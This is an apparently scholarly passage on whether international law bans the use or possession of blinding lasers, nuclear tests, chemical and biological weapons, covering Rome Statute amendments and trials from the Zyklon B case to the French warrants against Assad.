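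Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Blinding Laser Weapons (Rule 86)*, conclude that custom now forbids using blinding lasers in wars between states and in civil wars. They accept that the protocol was recent, but argue that its negotiation and adoption helped to create the custom. They cite the *North Sea* judgment, under which a treaty rule can become custom even within a short time. But abstaining is easy when few armies want the weapon, so uniform abstention is weak evidence of *opinio juris*. The customary rule is plausible but less secure than the one on gas.

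If the rule on blinding lasers exists, the observability view has trouble explaining it, because states had almost no attacks with these weapons to condemn, and so few of the accusations and denials that the view relies on. The view can more easily explain why the rule does not address possession. Armies have many lawful lasers, such as rangefinders, and outsiders could not easily tell which lasers were designed to blind.

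### Nuclear tests

Other states can usually detect a nuclear test, which is a stage in developing a weapon. Seismometers abroad recorded all six of North Korea's underground tests between 2006 and 2017, and tests in the atmosphere leave fallout. If visibility were enough to create a customary ban, there would probably be one on nuclear testing.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids its parties to conduct nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It does not cover underground tests, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections to distinguish them from earthquakes. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers all nuclear explosions but is not in force, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Detection shaped these treaties, since rivals were more willing to accept bans they could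 verify.

A state outside both treaties has only narrower duties. In its 1996 opinion, the ICJ affirmed that every state must ensure that activities under its control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. A test that sends fallout across a border could breach this duty, while a contained underground test might not. A state may also be bound by its own promise, as France was after it said in 1974 that it would stop atmospheric tests, or by a Security Council order, as North Korea is. A state that has signed but not ratified the 1996 treaty must not defeat that treaty's purpose, and a test explosion probably would.

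It is unsettled whether customary law forbids atmospheric testing as such. Australia asked the ICJ in 1973 to declare France's tests in the Pacific unlawful, but France's promise to stop allowed the judges to avoid the question. One of them, Sture Petrén, thought China's atmospheric tests were enough to show that no such custom existed. A customary ban on underground tests has even less support, because the nuclear powers carried out about 1,500 of them while their rivals recorded the seismic shocks.

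### Comparing the cases

| | Can other states see possession? | Do powerful states value it? | Does custom ban its use? | Does custom ban its possession? | Which explanation predicts the answers on custom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, eight states declare it | Yes | Not as such | No | Wider retaliation view on both; consent on possession only |
| Anti-personnel mines | Partly, through treaty declarations | Yes, several do | Contested; it clearly requires care | Probably not | Wider retaliation view on both; consent and observability on possession only |
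| Cluster munitions | Partly, through treaty declarations | Yes, several do | Contested | Probably not | As for mines |
| Blinding lasers | Rarely | Little | Yes, according to the ICRC study | No | Wider retaliation view on use; consent and observability on possession |
| Nuclear tests | Yes, the test itself | Yes | Does not apply | No settled ban on testing | Consent and wider retaliation view |

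Whether powerful states rely on a weapon explains most of the variation in the use bans. States have had few or no recent attacks with nuclear weapons or blinding lasers to condemn. If the ICRC study is right, a customary ban on use has formed for blinding lasers, which major armies could do without, but not for nuclear weapons. Mines cause plenty of visible harm for states to condemn, but governments that expect an invasion still want them.

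Chemical weapons fit this pattern if judged by what governments wanted them for. The major powers valued gas mainly as a response to gas, so a ban on possession would have hurt them far more than a ban on first use. By contrast, a minefield is useful against an invader who has no mines, and most nuclear powers wanted to deter more than nuclear attacks. States seem to resist whichever ban would take away the benefit they want from a weapon. This explanation becomes circular if the only evidence that states value a weapon is that custom does not ban it. For mines, there is separate evidence, including Poland's planned purchases and the American argument about Korea.

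The cases test the explanations of the possession gap much less well, because custom probably bans possession in none of them. The consent view predicts every answer in the possession column, but so would any theory that custom never restricts what states own. Lasers also count against the wider retaliation view, since few armies seem to want a blinding laser, yet no general rule forbids owning one. This may be partly because such lasers are hard to tell from rangefinders, so visibility may still be a secondary explanation.

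The evidence is also thinner than the table's five rows suggest, because they cover perhaps three separate cases. Nuclear weapons and nuclear tests involve mostly the same governments and the same policy of deterrence. The mine and cluster munition treaties came from overlapping campaigns. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both, and Lithuania left both because it feared Russia. The third case, lasers, depends on a customary rule that some lawyers doubt.

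## How use became a war crime and possession did not

The customary rule on blinding lasers, if it exists, forbids states from using them. Punishing a soldier who fires one requires a further rule that makes the act a crime. Most such rules for weapons are in Article 8 of the Rome Statute, which lists the war crimes that the International Criminal Court (ICC) can try. States wrote the list in 1998 and added weapons to it in 2010 and 2017. Each time, they criminalised "employing" a weapon but not making or storing one.

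### The quarrel over nuclear weapons at Rome

A draft at the 1998 Rome conference named chemical and bacteriological weapons, but the final text does not. *Chemical Weapons and Non-State Actors*, a chapter on gas attacks by armed groups, attributes the omission to a dispute over nuclear weapons. The draft provision was broad enough that it could also have covered nuclear weapons, so the nuclear powers rejected it. Non-nuclear states objected to a list that would condemn the weapons poorer countries could afford but leave out nuclear weapons, which a few powers relied on. To satisfy them, the negotiators dropped chemical weapons as well.

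The Rome Statute's drafters fell back on older language. For wars between states, Article 8 makes it a crime to employ "poison or poisoned weapons", a phrase from the Hague Regulations, or "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and all analogous liquids, materials or devices", which comes from the Geneva Protocol. The drafters did not copy the Protocol's next clause, on bacteriological warfare. The 1998 list therefore had no crime specific to spreading disease, although a prosecutor could have charged the deliberate infection of a town as an attack on civilians.

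Article 8 also has a general clause on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate, but it applies only to weapons listed in an annex. States have never agreed on the annex, so the clause has no effect.

The omission of biological weapons is poor evidence that any government considered them lawful. The delegates were arguing about nuclear weapons, and most of their governments had already joined the Biological Weapons Convention.

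### Which chemical weapons the gas clause covers

Some lawyers doubt that the gas clause covers every chemical weapon. The negotiators had the CWC's definition available but removed the words "chemical weapons", which suggests that they wanted something narrower. *Chemical Weapons and Non-State Actors* also cites the legal scholar William Schabas's argument that if "poison" covers modern chemical weapons, it might also cover nuclear weapons, which the drafters did not intend.

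The International Court of Justice had largely answered that second argument in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It held that states understood the Hague and Geneva wording to cover weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate. Sarin has no other effect, while a nuclear bomb also destroys with blast and heat. A judge can therefore apply the clause to sarin without also criminalising nuclear weapons.

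The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the negotiators kept the words that states had used to ban gas since 1925. Eighty governments had voted in 1969 for a reading of the Geneva Protocol that covered any chemical agent used for its toxic effects. Mustard agent and sarin are liquids at ordinary temperatures, so "analogous liquids" describes them well. The negotiators at Rome seem to have bargained over whether to name chemical weapons while leaving nuclear weapons unnamed, and there is no obvious reason anyone would have wanted to exempt nerve agents.

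The clause is still narrower than the CWC. Under the Elements of Crimes, a text that guides the Court's judges, the substance must ordinarily cause death or serious damage to health through its asphyxiating or toxic properties. Tear gas usually does neither, so a commander who used it to drive soldiers out of a trench would violate the CWC but probably would not commit this crime. Under a note that states attached to the same element, its threshold does not weaken existing or developing rules on chemical weapons. The CWC also counts precursors and unfilled munitions as chemical weapons, although neither can be used on its own to gas an enemy.

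When the Czech Republic accepted an extension of the gas clause in 2015, it declared that it interpreted the clause in line with the CWC, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article 8 of the Rome Statute*. The declaration does not bind the ICC's judges, and it suggests the Czech government thought the wording was open to dispute. The ICC has not yet ruled on what the clause covers.

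### The additions of 2010 and 2017

The Rome Statute's 1998 list of war crimes in civil wars included neither poison nor gas, although the Yugoslav tribunal had already held in *Tadić* that the ban on chemical weapons applied in such wars. Gassing a village could still be charged as an attack on civilians, but gassing only rebel fighters was not a crime on the list.

States closed this gap at a review conference in Kampala, Uganda, on 10 June 2010. Acting on a Belgian proposal, they extended the crimes of using poison, gas and expanding bullets to civil wars. The resolution's preamble, reprinted in the International Criminal Court's *Amendments to article 8 of the Rome Statute*, calls the poison and gas crimes serious violations "as reflected in customary international law". The conference added an understanding that using expanding bullets, which many police forces carry, is a crime only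 when done to "uselessly aggravate suffering", but it set no such condition for gas.

Belgium then proposed making it a war crime to use four more kinds of weapon. On 14 December 2017 the Assembly of States Parties, the yearly meeting of the Court's members, adopted three of the proposed crimes by consensus, for civil wars as well as wars between states. Its *Resolution on amendments to article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2017) covers weapons that use "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins, whatever their origin or method of production", weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect, and lasers designed to blind permanently.

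The drafters of the new crime took their definition of biological weapons almost word for word from Article I of the BWC and applied it to use, the one act that article leaves out.

Belgium's fourth proposal, on using anti-personnel mines, failed. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2017) left it on the agenda for later meetings. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *Historic activation of jurisdiction over crime of aggression at International Criminal Court*, Matthew Cannock of Amnesty International complained that many of the states that did not support the proposal had ratified the mine ban. His complaint is politically fair, but the two positions are legally compatible because a government can promise not to lay mines and still object to trying foreign soldiers whose countries made no such promise.

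Even the other three crimes met some resistance. Several delegations questioned whether the list needed new weapons but did not block consensus, and one disassociated itself from the decision.

### Whom the amendments bind

The Assembly's adoption of an amendment does not allow the ICC to try the new crime wherever it happens, though people often assume it does. In 2019 the Swiss foreign ministry announced that the ICC would "from now on" be able to prosecute the starvation of civilians in civil wars, which the Assembly had just added to Article 8. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller replied in *The Rome Statute's Flawed Amendment Regime* (2019), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, that the ministry had considerably overstated the amendment's effect.

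Under Article 121(5) of the Statute, an amendment to the list of crimes takes effect only for the members that accept it, one year after each does so. If a member has not accepted the amendment, the Court has no jurisdiction over the new crime "when committed by that State Party's nationals or on its territory". States that join the ICC later may also decline the new crimes, and any member may accept some of the three and not the others.

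The biological amendment first entered into force on 2 April 2020, for Luxembourg alone, a year after Luxembourg ratified it. The amendment on undetectable fragments took effect the same day, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to article 8 of the Rome Statute*. By May 2026 the biological amendment had 27 parties, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article 8 of the Rome Statute*. Poland accepted it on 8 July, as the United Nations' *Amendment to Article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2026) records, and Ireland did so in September, bringing the total to 29. That is less than a quarter of the ICC's membership, which Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* puts at 125. The Kampala amendment on gas in civil wars has 50 acceptances. Britain and France, the only nuclear powers in the ICC, have accepted neither amendment.

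In the preamble to the 2017 resolution, ICC members confirmed their understanding that "the same principle" also applies to states that have not joined the Statute, so the Court could not try their nationals for the new crimes either. The table shows the result for a war between states, assuming the Security Council has not referred the situation to the Court and no state outside the ICC has specially accepted its jurisdiction.

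| Attacker's state | Where the attack happens | Can the ICC try use of gas (1998)? | Can the ICC try use of germs (2017)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member that accepted the amendment | Member that accepted it | Yes | Yes |
| Member that did not accept it | Member that accepted it | Yes | No |
| Member that accepted it | Member that did not accept it | Yes | No |
| Non-member | Member that accepted it | Yes | Disputed |
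| Non-member | Non-member | No | No |

Heller disagrees with the preamble, which would make the answer in the fourth row "no." In *Why the New Weapons Amendments (Should) Apply to Non-States Parties* (Opinio Juris, 2018), he points out that Article 121(5) protects only members and that nothing in the amended Statute exempts non-members. Their exemption appears only in the resolution's preamble, and Article 21 requires judges to apply the Statute first. When the members wanted to exempt non-members from the crime of aggression, they wrote the exemption into the Statute, which would have been unnecessary if a preamble were enough.

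Heller also thinks the exemption makes no sense as policy. Russia is outside the ICC, and Ukraine has accepted the biological amendment. If the preamble has legal effect, the Court could try a Russian officer for gassing Ukrainian soldiers but not for infecting them with smallpox. His own example, ricin used in Georgia, is less convincing because ricin is a toxin and the 1998 crime of employing poison may already cover it.

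Heller concedes that the best reply to his argument rests on the preamble. Under the law of treaties, a preamble is part of the context for interpreting a text, and this one records what the members meant when they adopted the amendments by consensus. He answers that most lawyers, and apparently the Court, give priority to the plain meaning of the words. His reading fits the Statute better, but a judge who cared about what the members had agreed could reasonably reject it.

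Under either reading, these limits apply to the ICC, and germ warfare remains unlawful everywhere. A French soldier who spread disease would still break customary law, and a national court with jurisdiction could try him. Heller would prefer new crimes to bind every member of the Court once enough members had ratified them, as other amendments do once seven-eighths have ratified, and would let dissenters leave. He thinks a government would be "crazy" to accept a crime it might someday want to commit. States evidently preferred to choose whether to accept each new crime, much as they have insisted that limits on their arsenals require their consent.

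### Whether the new crimes were already customary

Before the 2017 vote, the members disagreed about whether customary law already treated these acts as crimes. *Customary International Law and the Addition of New War Crimes* (Akande, 2018) quotes the working group's account of the debate. A few delegations doubted Belgium's claim that the proposed crimes reflected custom, and a few argued that the Statute should list only, or almost only, customary crimes. Others replied that nothing in the Statute required this, and that Article 8 had already gone beyond custom in 1998 by including the recruitment of children and attacks on peacekeepers.

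Akande, an international lawyer, rejects both examples. The Statute criminalizes attacks on peacekeepers only while the peacekeepers have the protection of civilians, so the crime is a special case of attacking civilians. Most delegations at Rome considered recruiting children a customary crime, and a court in Sierra Leone later held that it had become one by 1996. Akande finds that the drafters in 1998 were more inclined to omit customary crimes than to create new ones.

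The dispute affected the final wording. The 2017 resolution describes the new crimes as serious violations of "the laws applicable" in armed conflict and, unlike the Kampala resolution, does not mention customary law. The omission is weak evidence that using biological weapons is not a crime under customary law, because the same sentence had to cover blinding lasers and weapons that injure with undetectable fragments, for which the case for custom is weaker. Akande takes no position on whether the three crimes as a group are customary, but thinks few people would doubt that using biological weapons is.

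Whether a crime is customary matters most when the ICC acts without the consent of the accused's state. The Security Council can refer a situation in a non-member state to the Court, and a non-member can accept the Court's jurisdiction for a particular situation. Either step usually comes after the alleged crimes. If a general from a non-member state orders the use of a blinding laser and the Council refers the war to the Court a year later, he can object that the act was not a crime for him when he did it, so punishing him would violate the principle of legality, which forbids retroactive criminal law. That objection fails if custom already made the act a crime.

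The second problem is that officials are ordinarily immune from foreign courts for what they do on behalf of their state. Akande sees a good argument that this immunity does not extend to international crimes, and the International Law Commission took a similar view in 2017. But if an act is a crime only under a treaty that the official's state never joined, the immunity remains. Other states then have no power to arrest the official for it and, in Akande's view, cannot give the ICC a power they lack.

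Akande therefore sees some use in the preamble that Heller attacks, because a court that does not try outsiders for the new crimes avoids these difficulties. The drawback is that different people face different crimes before the same court. He also doubts that the limits in Article 121(5) stop applying when the Security Council makes a referral, whereas Heller treats referrals as the main practical use of new crimes.

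Some evidence suggests that states regard using chemical weapons as a crime regardless of which treaties they have signed. According to *Chemical Weapons and Non-State Actors*, the European Union told the OPCW in 2016 that such use is "a violation of international law, a war crime, and a crime against humanity". Germany, India, Singapore and others made similar statements. India and Singapore are not parties to the Rome Statute, so that treaty does not explain their view. The EU's description is too broad in one respect, because a gas attack is a crime against humanity only if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Governments have not said the same about people who merely store chemical weapons.

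### Why storing a weapon is not a war crime

Under the elements that the Assembly of States Parties adopted in 2017, a prosecutor charging someone with using a biological weapon must prove that the use took place during an armed conflict and was connected with it. The prosecutor must also prove that the accused knew the facts that made the situation an armed conflict. The other weapons crimes also require a connection to an armed conflict, which in the states parties' view keeps police operations outside the Court's jurisdiction. Guarding a store of nerve gas in peacetime does not meet this requirement because there is no armed conflict.

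This cannot be the whole explanation, because governments also make weapons during wars. Filling shells with sarin for a current offensive is closely connected with an armed conflict, but the factory's director does not commit the listed crime until somebody fires the shells, because the crime is employing them. States could have listed wartime production as well and chose not to.

The choice to criminalize use but not possession follows from the definition of a war crime as a serious breach of the laws of war. Those laws contain no general rule against possessing a weapon. In *Tadić*, the Yugoslav tribunal also required the breach to have grave consequences for the victim, and a stored weapon has not yet harmed anyone.

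The factory director may still be liable once there is an attack. Article 25 of the Statute covers people who help with someone else's crime or attempted crime, including by providing the means, if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. If the war ends before anyone tries to use the shells, there is no such crime for him to have assisted.

Article 8's omission of possession does not show that possession is lawful. The list covers only crimes serious enough for an international court, and Article 10 preserves other existing or developing rules. If a customary ban on possession exists, it binds states but need not make anyone a criminal. The CWC also separates state obligations from individual crimes. According to *Chemical Weapons and Non-State Actors*, the CWC does not declare any act a crime under international law, whereas the Genocide Convention declares genocide to be one.

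### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

In the late 1990s the Harvard Sussex Program, an academic group that studied chemical and biological weapons, tried to fill this gap. Its directors, the biologist Matthew Meselson and the British researcher Julian Perry Robinson, worked with legal advisers to draft a convention that would make it an international crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use a chemical or biological weapon. The draft also covered people who ordered or assisted these acts, and it made no exception for officials or heads of state.

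The draft could have applied to a peacetime weapons programme because it did not require an armed conflict. Like the treaties on hijacking and torture, it would have obliged each party to prosecute or extradite any suspect found on its territory, whatever the suspect's nationality and wherever the act took place. It did not rely on an international court. A scientist who had run a secret anthrax programme could then have risked arrest when travelling to any participating state.

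States have never adopted the convention. It would have worked best against private offenders and officials of countries that joined it. An official of a country that had not joined could have raised the two objections Akande describes, and these would have been stronger against a charge of stockpiling than against a charge of use. Customary international law probably does not forbid that country to possess chemical weapons, let alone make possession a crime for its officials. If a state party arrested such an official for building an arsenal on his government's orders, it would be punishing an official act that his own state was free to authorise.

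### Duties to punish possession under national law

The BWC and CWC rely on national law to ban possession by individuals. Under Article IV of the BWC, each party must take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. The article does not mention criminal penalties, so governments have some freedom in how they comply. Neither Article IV nor Article I mentions use.

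The CWC is more exact. Under Article VII, each party must pass criminal laws that forbid people and companies on its territory, and its nationals abroad, to do anything the treaty forbids the state to do. This includes production and stockpiling as well as use, so *Chemical Weapons and Non-State Actors* is too narrow in describing the duty as limited to use. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 sets the same maximum sentence, life imprisonment, for possessing a chemical weapon as for using one.

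National law therefore often treats possession as severely as use. But governments enforce national law, which is a serious weakness when the government itself owns the weapons. The Soviet Union was bound by Article IV while Biopreparat's scientists were making biological weapons on its orders, and Soviet prosecutors were not going to charge them.

States outside the treaties still have a narrower duty, under Security Council resolution 1540, to punish private groups that acquire or possess these weapons. If Egypt had a nerve gas depot, an Egyptian officer who guarded it in peacetime would commit no international crime, and neither treaty would require Egypt to make his work a crime under Egyptian law.

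## Trials for chemical and biological weapons

Courts have rarely tried anyone just for possessing a chemical or biological weapon. Almost every conviction for an international crime involving these weapons has followed an attack or a killing that the accused ordered, joined or helped to supply. When no attack was proved, courts have used ordinary national laws on exports, tax or murder to punish people who made or sold the materials.

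### Businessmen who sold the chemicals

A British military court heard the Zyklon B case in Hamburg from 1 to 8 March 1946. The case concerned the murder of prisoners, not chemical warfare. *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), the United Nations War Crimes Commission's official law report, describes it as a trial of German industrialists for complicity in killing interned Allied civilians with poison gas. Zyklon B was a brand of hydrogen cyanide that farms, ships and armies used against vermin. The defendants were Bruno Tesch, who owned the firm that sold it to the SS, his deputy Karl Weinbacher, and the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn.

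The prosecution relied on Article 46 of the Hague Regulations, which obliges an occupying army to respect the lives of civilians. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said that a conviction required proof that the camps had killed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. The main dispute was over what the accused knew. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch advised officials to kill Jews with the gas. Tesch denied this. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death and acquitted Drosihn, who had no influence over sales. The British hangman Albert Pierrepoint hanged Tesch and Weinbacher at Hameln on 16 May 1946, according to Executed Today (2017).

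Tesch could lawfully make, store and sell the chemical, but he was guilty because he knew what his customers were doing with it. The court did not have to decide whether the bans on poison or gas covered its use in the camps. The case therefore helps show when suppliers are liable, but it provides almost no evidence of a customary ban on chemical weapons.

Dutch judges later used similar reasoning about a weapon of war. Frans van Anraat sold Iraq 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas, in the 1980s, according to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009). Prosecutors charged him with complicity in genocide and in war crimes. The war crimes charges covered gas attacks on the Kurds at Halabja and elsewhere, and on Iranian territory, according to *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands*. These charges were based on a 1952 Dutch statute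 that punishes anyone who violates "the laws and customs of war". The statute did not list those laws, so the judges had to find them in international law.

The District Court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes on 23 December 2005 and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. On 9 May 2007 the Court of Appeal raised the sentence to 17 years. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction on 30 June 2009 but reduced the sentence by six months, to 16 and a half years, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*.

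The genocide charge failed because prosecutors could not prove that van Anraat knew of any genocidal intent. The District Court held that the attacks on the Kurds were genocide, as JURIST's *Dutch court rules Kurd gassing genocide, convicts businessman of war crimes complicity* (2005) reported. But it found no proof that he knew the Iraqi leaders meant to destroy the Kurds as a group, and he had shipped the materials before the mass attacks on Kurdish villages, according to the Taipei Times (2005). The Court of Appeal also acquitted him of genocide, but left open whether the Iraqi leaders had genocidal intent. It had no such doubt about war crimes, because the evidence showed he knew Iraq would use the weapons against its enemies, as *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal* explains.

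Van Anraat then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the definition of his crime was too vague, but the judges rejected this in July 2010. According to JURIST's *European rights court rejects appeal of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2010), they found that using mustard gas was clearly a crime when he made the sales, and they treated the ban as an established custom of war. The ruling is strong evidence for the customary rule, because the Geneva Protocol, which bound both Iran and Iraq, does not make individuals criminally liable.

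The Dutch appeal judges also warned that traders in weapons materials would face prosecution and long prison terms if they were not more careful (quoted in Disarmament Insight, *War crimes*, 2009). The warning was broader than the conviction, which depended on Iraq's use of the gas.

### Japanese biological warfare and the Khabarovsk trial

A Soviet military tribunal came closest to punishing the preparation of these weapons as a war crime. In the last week of December 1949, it tried twelve Japanese servicemen in Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, for making and using biological weapons. The most senior was General Otozo Yamada, the last commander of Japan's army in occupied Manchuria. Six defendants came from Unit 731 or its branches, which grew plague and other germs in Manchuria and infected prisoners to study the diseases. The others included the army's medical and veterinary chiefs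 and men from other germ warfare units.

The tribunal applied a 1943 Soviet decree that punished people who had killed or tortured Soviet civilians and prisoners of war. It convicted all twelve defendants and sentenced them to between 2 and 25 years in labour camps. The Soviet Union had abolished the death penalty in 1947, so 25 years was the maximum. Yamada received the maximum sentence. He had taken command only in July 1944, after the best-documented germ attacks on Chinese towns, so his conviction depended heavily on preparations for biological warfare and on the experiments. The two shortest sentences went to junior laboratory workers who had helped grow bacteria.

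Western governments and newspapers largely dismissed the trial as communist propaganda (*Soviet War Crimes Policy in the Far East*, 2014). Suspicion was reasonable because the defendants had spent four years in Soviet captivity, all of them confessed, Soviet lawyers defended them, and the hearings took less than a week. The United States also had a reason to discredit the trial, because it had given the unit's founder, Shiro Ishii, and his colleagues immunity in return for their data.

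Later evidence confirmed much of what the defendants described. Pacific Atrocities Education's *The Khabarovsk War Crimes Trial* calls the trial the first time scientists from the unit came forward about their crimes. In 2002 a Tokyo court accepted that the unit had waged germ warfare in China, though it refused the victims compensation. The confessions can be true even though the procedure was unfair. But the convictions are poor evidence that customary law made it a crime to produce biological weapons, because the trial was unfair and the national decree it applied did not mention those weapons.

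### The Iraqi High Tribunal

After the American-led invasion of 2003, Iraq set up a special tribunal to try members of Saddam Hussein's government, including the men who had ordered the attacks that van Anraat's chemicals made possible. Its second major case concerned the Anfal, the 1988 campaign in which Iraqi forces destroyed Kurdish villages, gassed some of them, and shot tens of thousands of people. Saddam was a defendant until Iraq hanged him in December 2006 for other killings.

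On 24 June 2007 the tribunal convicted Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as Chemical Ali, of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It sentenced him and the generals Sultan Hashim Ahmad and Hussein Rashid Mohammed to death. Two intelligence officials received life sentences, and the judges acquitted a former governor for lack of evidence. In the separate Halabja case, the tribunal sentenced al-Majid to death again on 17 January 2010 and gave Sultan Hashim and two others prison terms of 10 to 15 years. Iraq hanged al-Majid eight days later.

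The Iraqi tribunal's statute took its war crimes from the Rome Statute's original list, which did not cover the use of gas in civil wars. Prosecutors could still charge the gassing of Kurdish villagers as murder or as an attack on civilians. Defence lawyers objected that Iraqi law had contained no international crimes in 1988. In response, the tribunal cited customary international law and treaties Iraq had joined, such as the Genocide Convention.

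These judgments should be used with some caution as evidence of law. The Iraqi government replaced the presiding judge in the Anfal case in September 2006, after he said to Saddam in court that Saddam had not been a dictator. Also, most of the victims were shot, so the judges could have reached nearly the same verdict if al-Majid had never used gas.

### Bashar al-Assad and the immunity of a sitting president

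In France a different customary rule prevented judges from applying the ban on gas to a serving head of state. On 4 March 2021 a French-Syrian woman and an association filed a complaint over two sarin attacks near Damascus on 5 and 21 August 2013. The investigating judges concluded that Syrian military units had carried out the attacks and that the chain of command for chemical weapons answered directly to the president, Bashar al-Assad. On 13 November 2023, while he was still in office, they issued a warrant for his arrest for complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes.

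France's anti-terrorism prosecutors had advised against the warrant, according to a hearing summary by the Open Society Justice Initiative (2025), and they challenged it. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld it on 26 June 2024. The judges held that immunity did not protect Assad, because gassing one's own population is not a normal function of a head of state. They added that a peremptory norm forbids the use of chemical weapons, that Syria would never try him, and that no international court had jurisdiction.

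The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, annulled the warrant on 25 July 2025 in *Ruling no. 685 B+R* (2025). It reasoned that serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have *personal immunity*, a customary rule that protects them from foreign criminal courts for everything they do, official or private. Assad's immunity therefore applied whether or not gassing civilians was one of his proper functions. It also applied even though France refused to recognise his government, because otherwise any state could remove another president's immunity by withdrawing recognition.

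The peremptory norm did not help the complainants either. The judges followed the ICJ's reasoning in its 2012 judgment on Germany's immunity from Italian lawsuits. Rules on immunity determine which court may hear a case, and rules on weapons determine whether the conduct was lawful, so the two do not conflict, however important the rules on weapons may be. The Court of Cassation then considered whether states had made an exception for international crimes. It cited a 2016 report to the International Law Commission that had found neither a customary exception nor a trend towards one. In the court's view, the Security Council's 2013 demand for accountability for chemical attacks in Syria did not affect immunity, and the CWC contains no rule on immunity.

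Opinio Juris' *The French Court of Cassation Endorses Head of State Absolute Personal Immunity* (2025) objects that the judges ignored evidence from the Second World War without explaining why. The reporting judge had found no foreign supreme court that limited personal immunity for international crimes, but she had expressly excluded that war's crimes. The objection exposes a gap in the reasoning, but showing that states now accept an exception would take much more recent practice.

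The case could continue after the ruling because personal immunity ends when a leader leaves office. A former president keeps only *functional immunity*, which covers official acts. According to FIDH (2025), a human rights federation that took part in the case, the same judges decided in a companion ruling on Adib Mayaleh, a former governor of Syria's central bank, that functional immunity is no defence to genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Assad had fled to Moscow in December 2024. The Court of Cassation still annulled the old warrant, because a warrant's legality depends on the facts on the day it is issued, but it stated that the annulment did not affect any warrant issued after he lost power.

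French judges issued a new arrest warrant for Assad over the 2013 attacks four days later, on 29 July, according to *Assad targeted by new French arrest warrant*. The Media Line's *New Syrian Chemical Weapons Find Could Help Prosecute Perpetrators of War Crimes* reports that French courts ruled such crimes outside a head of state's immunity, but that was the Court of Appeal's view, which the higher court rejected. If North Korea gassed Seoul, French courts would have to recognize Kim Jong Un's immunity while he led the country, but they could issue warrants for his generals.

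The French case now has a suspect in custody. Lebanese authorities arrested Bassam al-Hassan, a former general and adviser to Assad, in Beirut on 18 November 2026 and extradited him on 2 December. The next day France charged him with complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes, according to The Times of Israel's *France charges Syrian ex-general over chemical weapons attacks* (2026). He had been the link between the presidency and the research centre that developed Syria's chemical weapons, but the charges concern the August 2013 attacks, not his years of work with the centre. He has not commented publicly on the allegations.

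### Germany, Sweden and Syria's own courts

Syrian survivors and human rights groups also filed criminal complaints in Germany in 2020 and in Sweden in 2021 over the 2013 attacks and a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Both countries claim universal jurisdiction, the power to try certain crimes wherever they happen and whoever commits them. Neither complaint is known to have led to an indictment for a chemical attack.

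Customary international law would matter more in a Swedish trial than in a German one. Since 2002, German law has expressly made it a war crime to use chemical or biological weapons, in civil wars as well as wars between states. Sweden passed a detailed statute only in 2014. Swedish courts trying a 2013 attack would have to apply an older provision that punished serious breaches of treaties or of generally recognised principles of humanitarian law, including the use of any weapon that international law prohibits.

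Syria itself may try more people for chemical weapons crimes than any foreign court. In May 2026 its envoy to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, announced that the new government had detained 18 suspects, including senior generals, according to NDTV Profit's *'Chemical Munitions Found'*. He withheld their names because the investigation was continuing, but said at least four were on American, British or European sanctions lists. On 13 October the foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said 18 suspects were in custody and appearing before a specialised court, according to UA.News' *Syria says 18 suspects detained over chemical attacks*.

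Depending on the charges, these cases could test the distinction between use and possession. Katoub described people suspected of involvement in the weapons programme, while al-Shaibani spoke of cases about chemical attacks. In July, Syria also announced the arrest of an unnamed man who had overseen sarin stores and weapons production (Al-Janidi and Sio, 2026, *Syria arrests former Assad-era official in charge of sarin stockpiles*). A conviction only for running the stores would be very unusual.

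On 11 August 2026, a Damascus criminal court sentenced Assad and his brother Maher to death in their absence. *Syrian court sentences Assad, his brother to death in absentia* (Altawell, 2026) lists Assad's convictions as premeditated murder, torture, arbitrary detention and crimes against humanity. The reported counts do not include a chemical attack.

### Making and supplying weapons under national law

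Wouter Basson, an army doctor, ran Project Coast, the secret chemical and biological weapons programme of South Africa's apartheid government. Prosecutors charged him with murder, conspiracy, fraud and drug offences, but not with developing the weapons. They alleged that he had supplied drugs that soldiers used to kill captured Namibian guerrillas. The trial judge dismissed the charges of conspiracy to kill people abroad at the start, and in April 2002 acquitted Basson of all the others. In 2005 the Constitutional Court held that the judge had been wrong to dismiss the conspiracy charges, but prosecutors decided not to try Basson again. South Africa had belonged to the BWC since 1975, so the programme may well have broken the treaty, but a breach by the state did not by itself make Basson criminally liable.

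Exporters have been easier to convict. In June 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced the German industrialist Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen to five years in prison for illegal exports and tax evasion, because his company had helped Libya build a poison gas factory at Rabta. No treaty then forbade Libya to own chemical weapons, so its government was probably free to have the factory.

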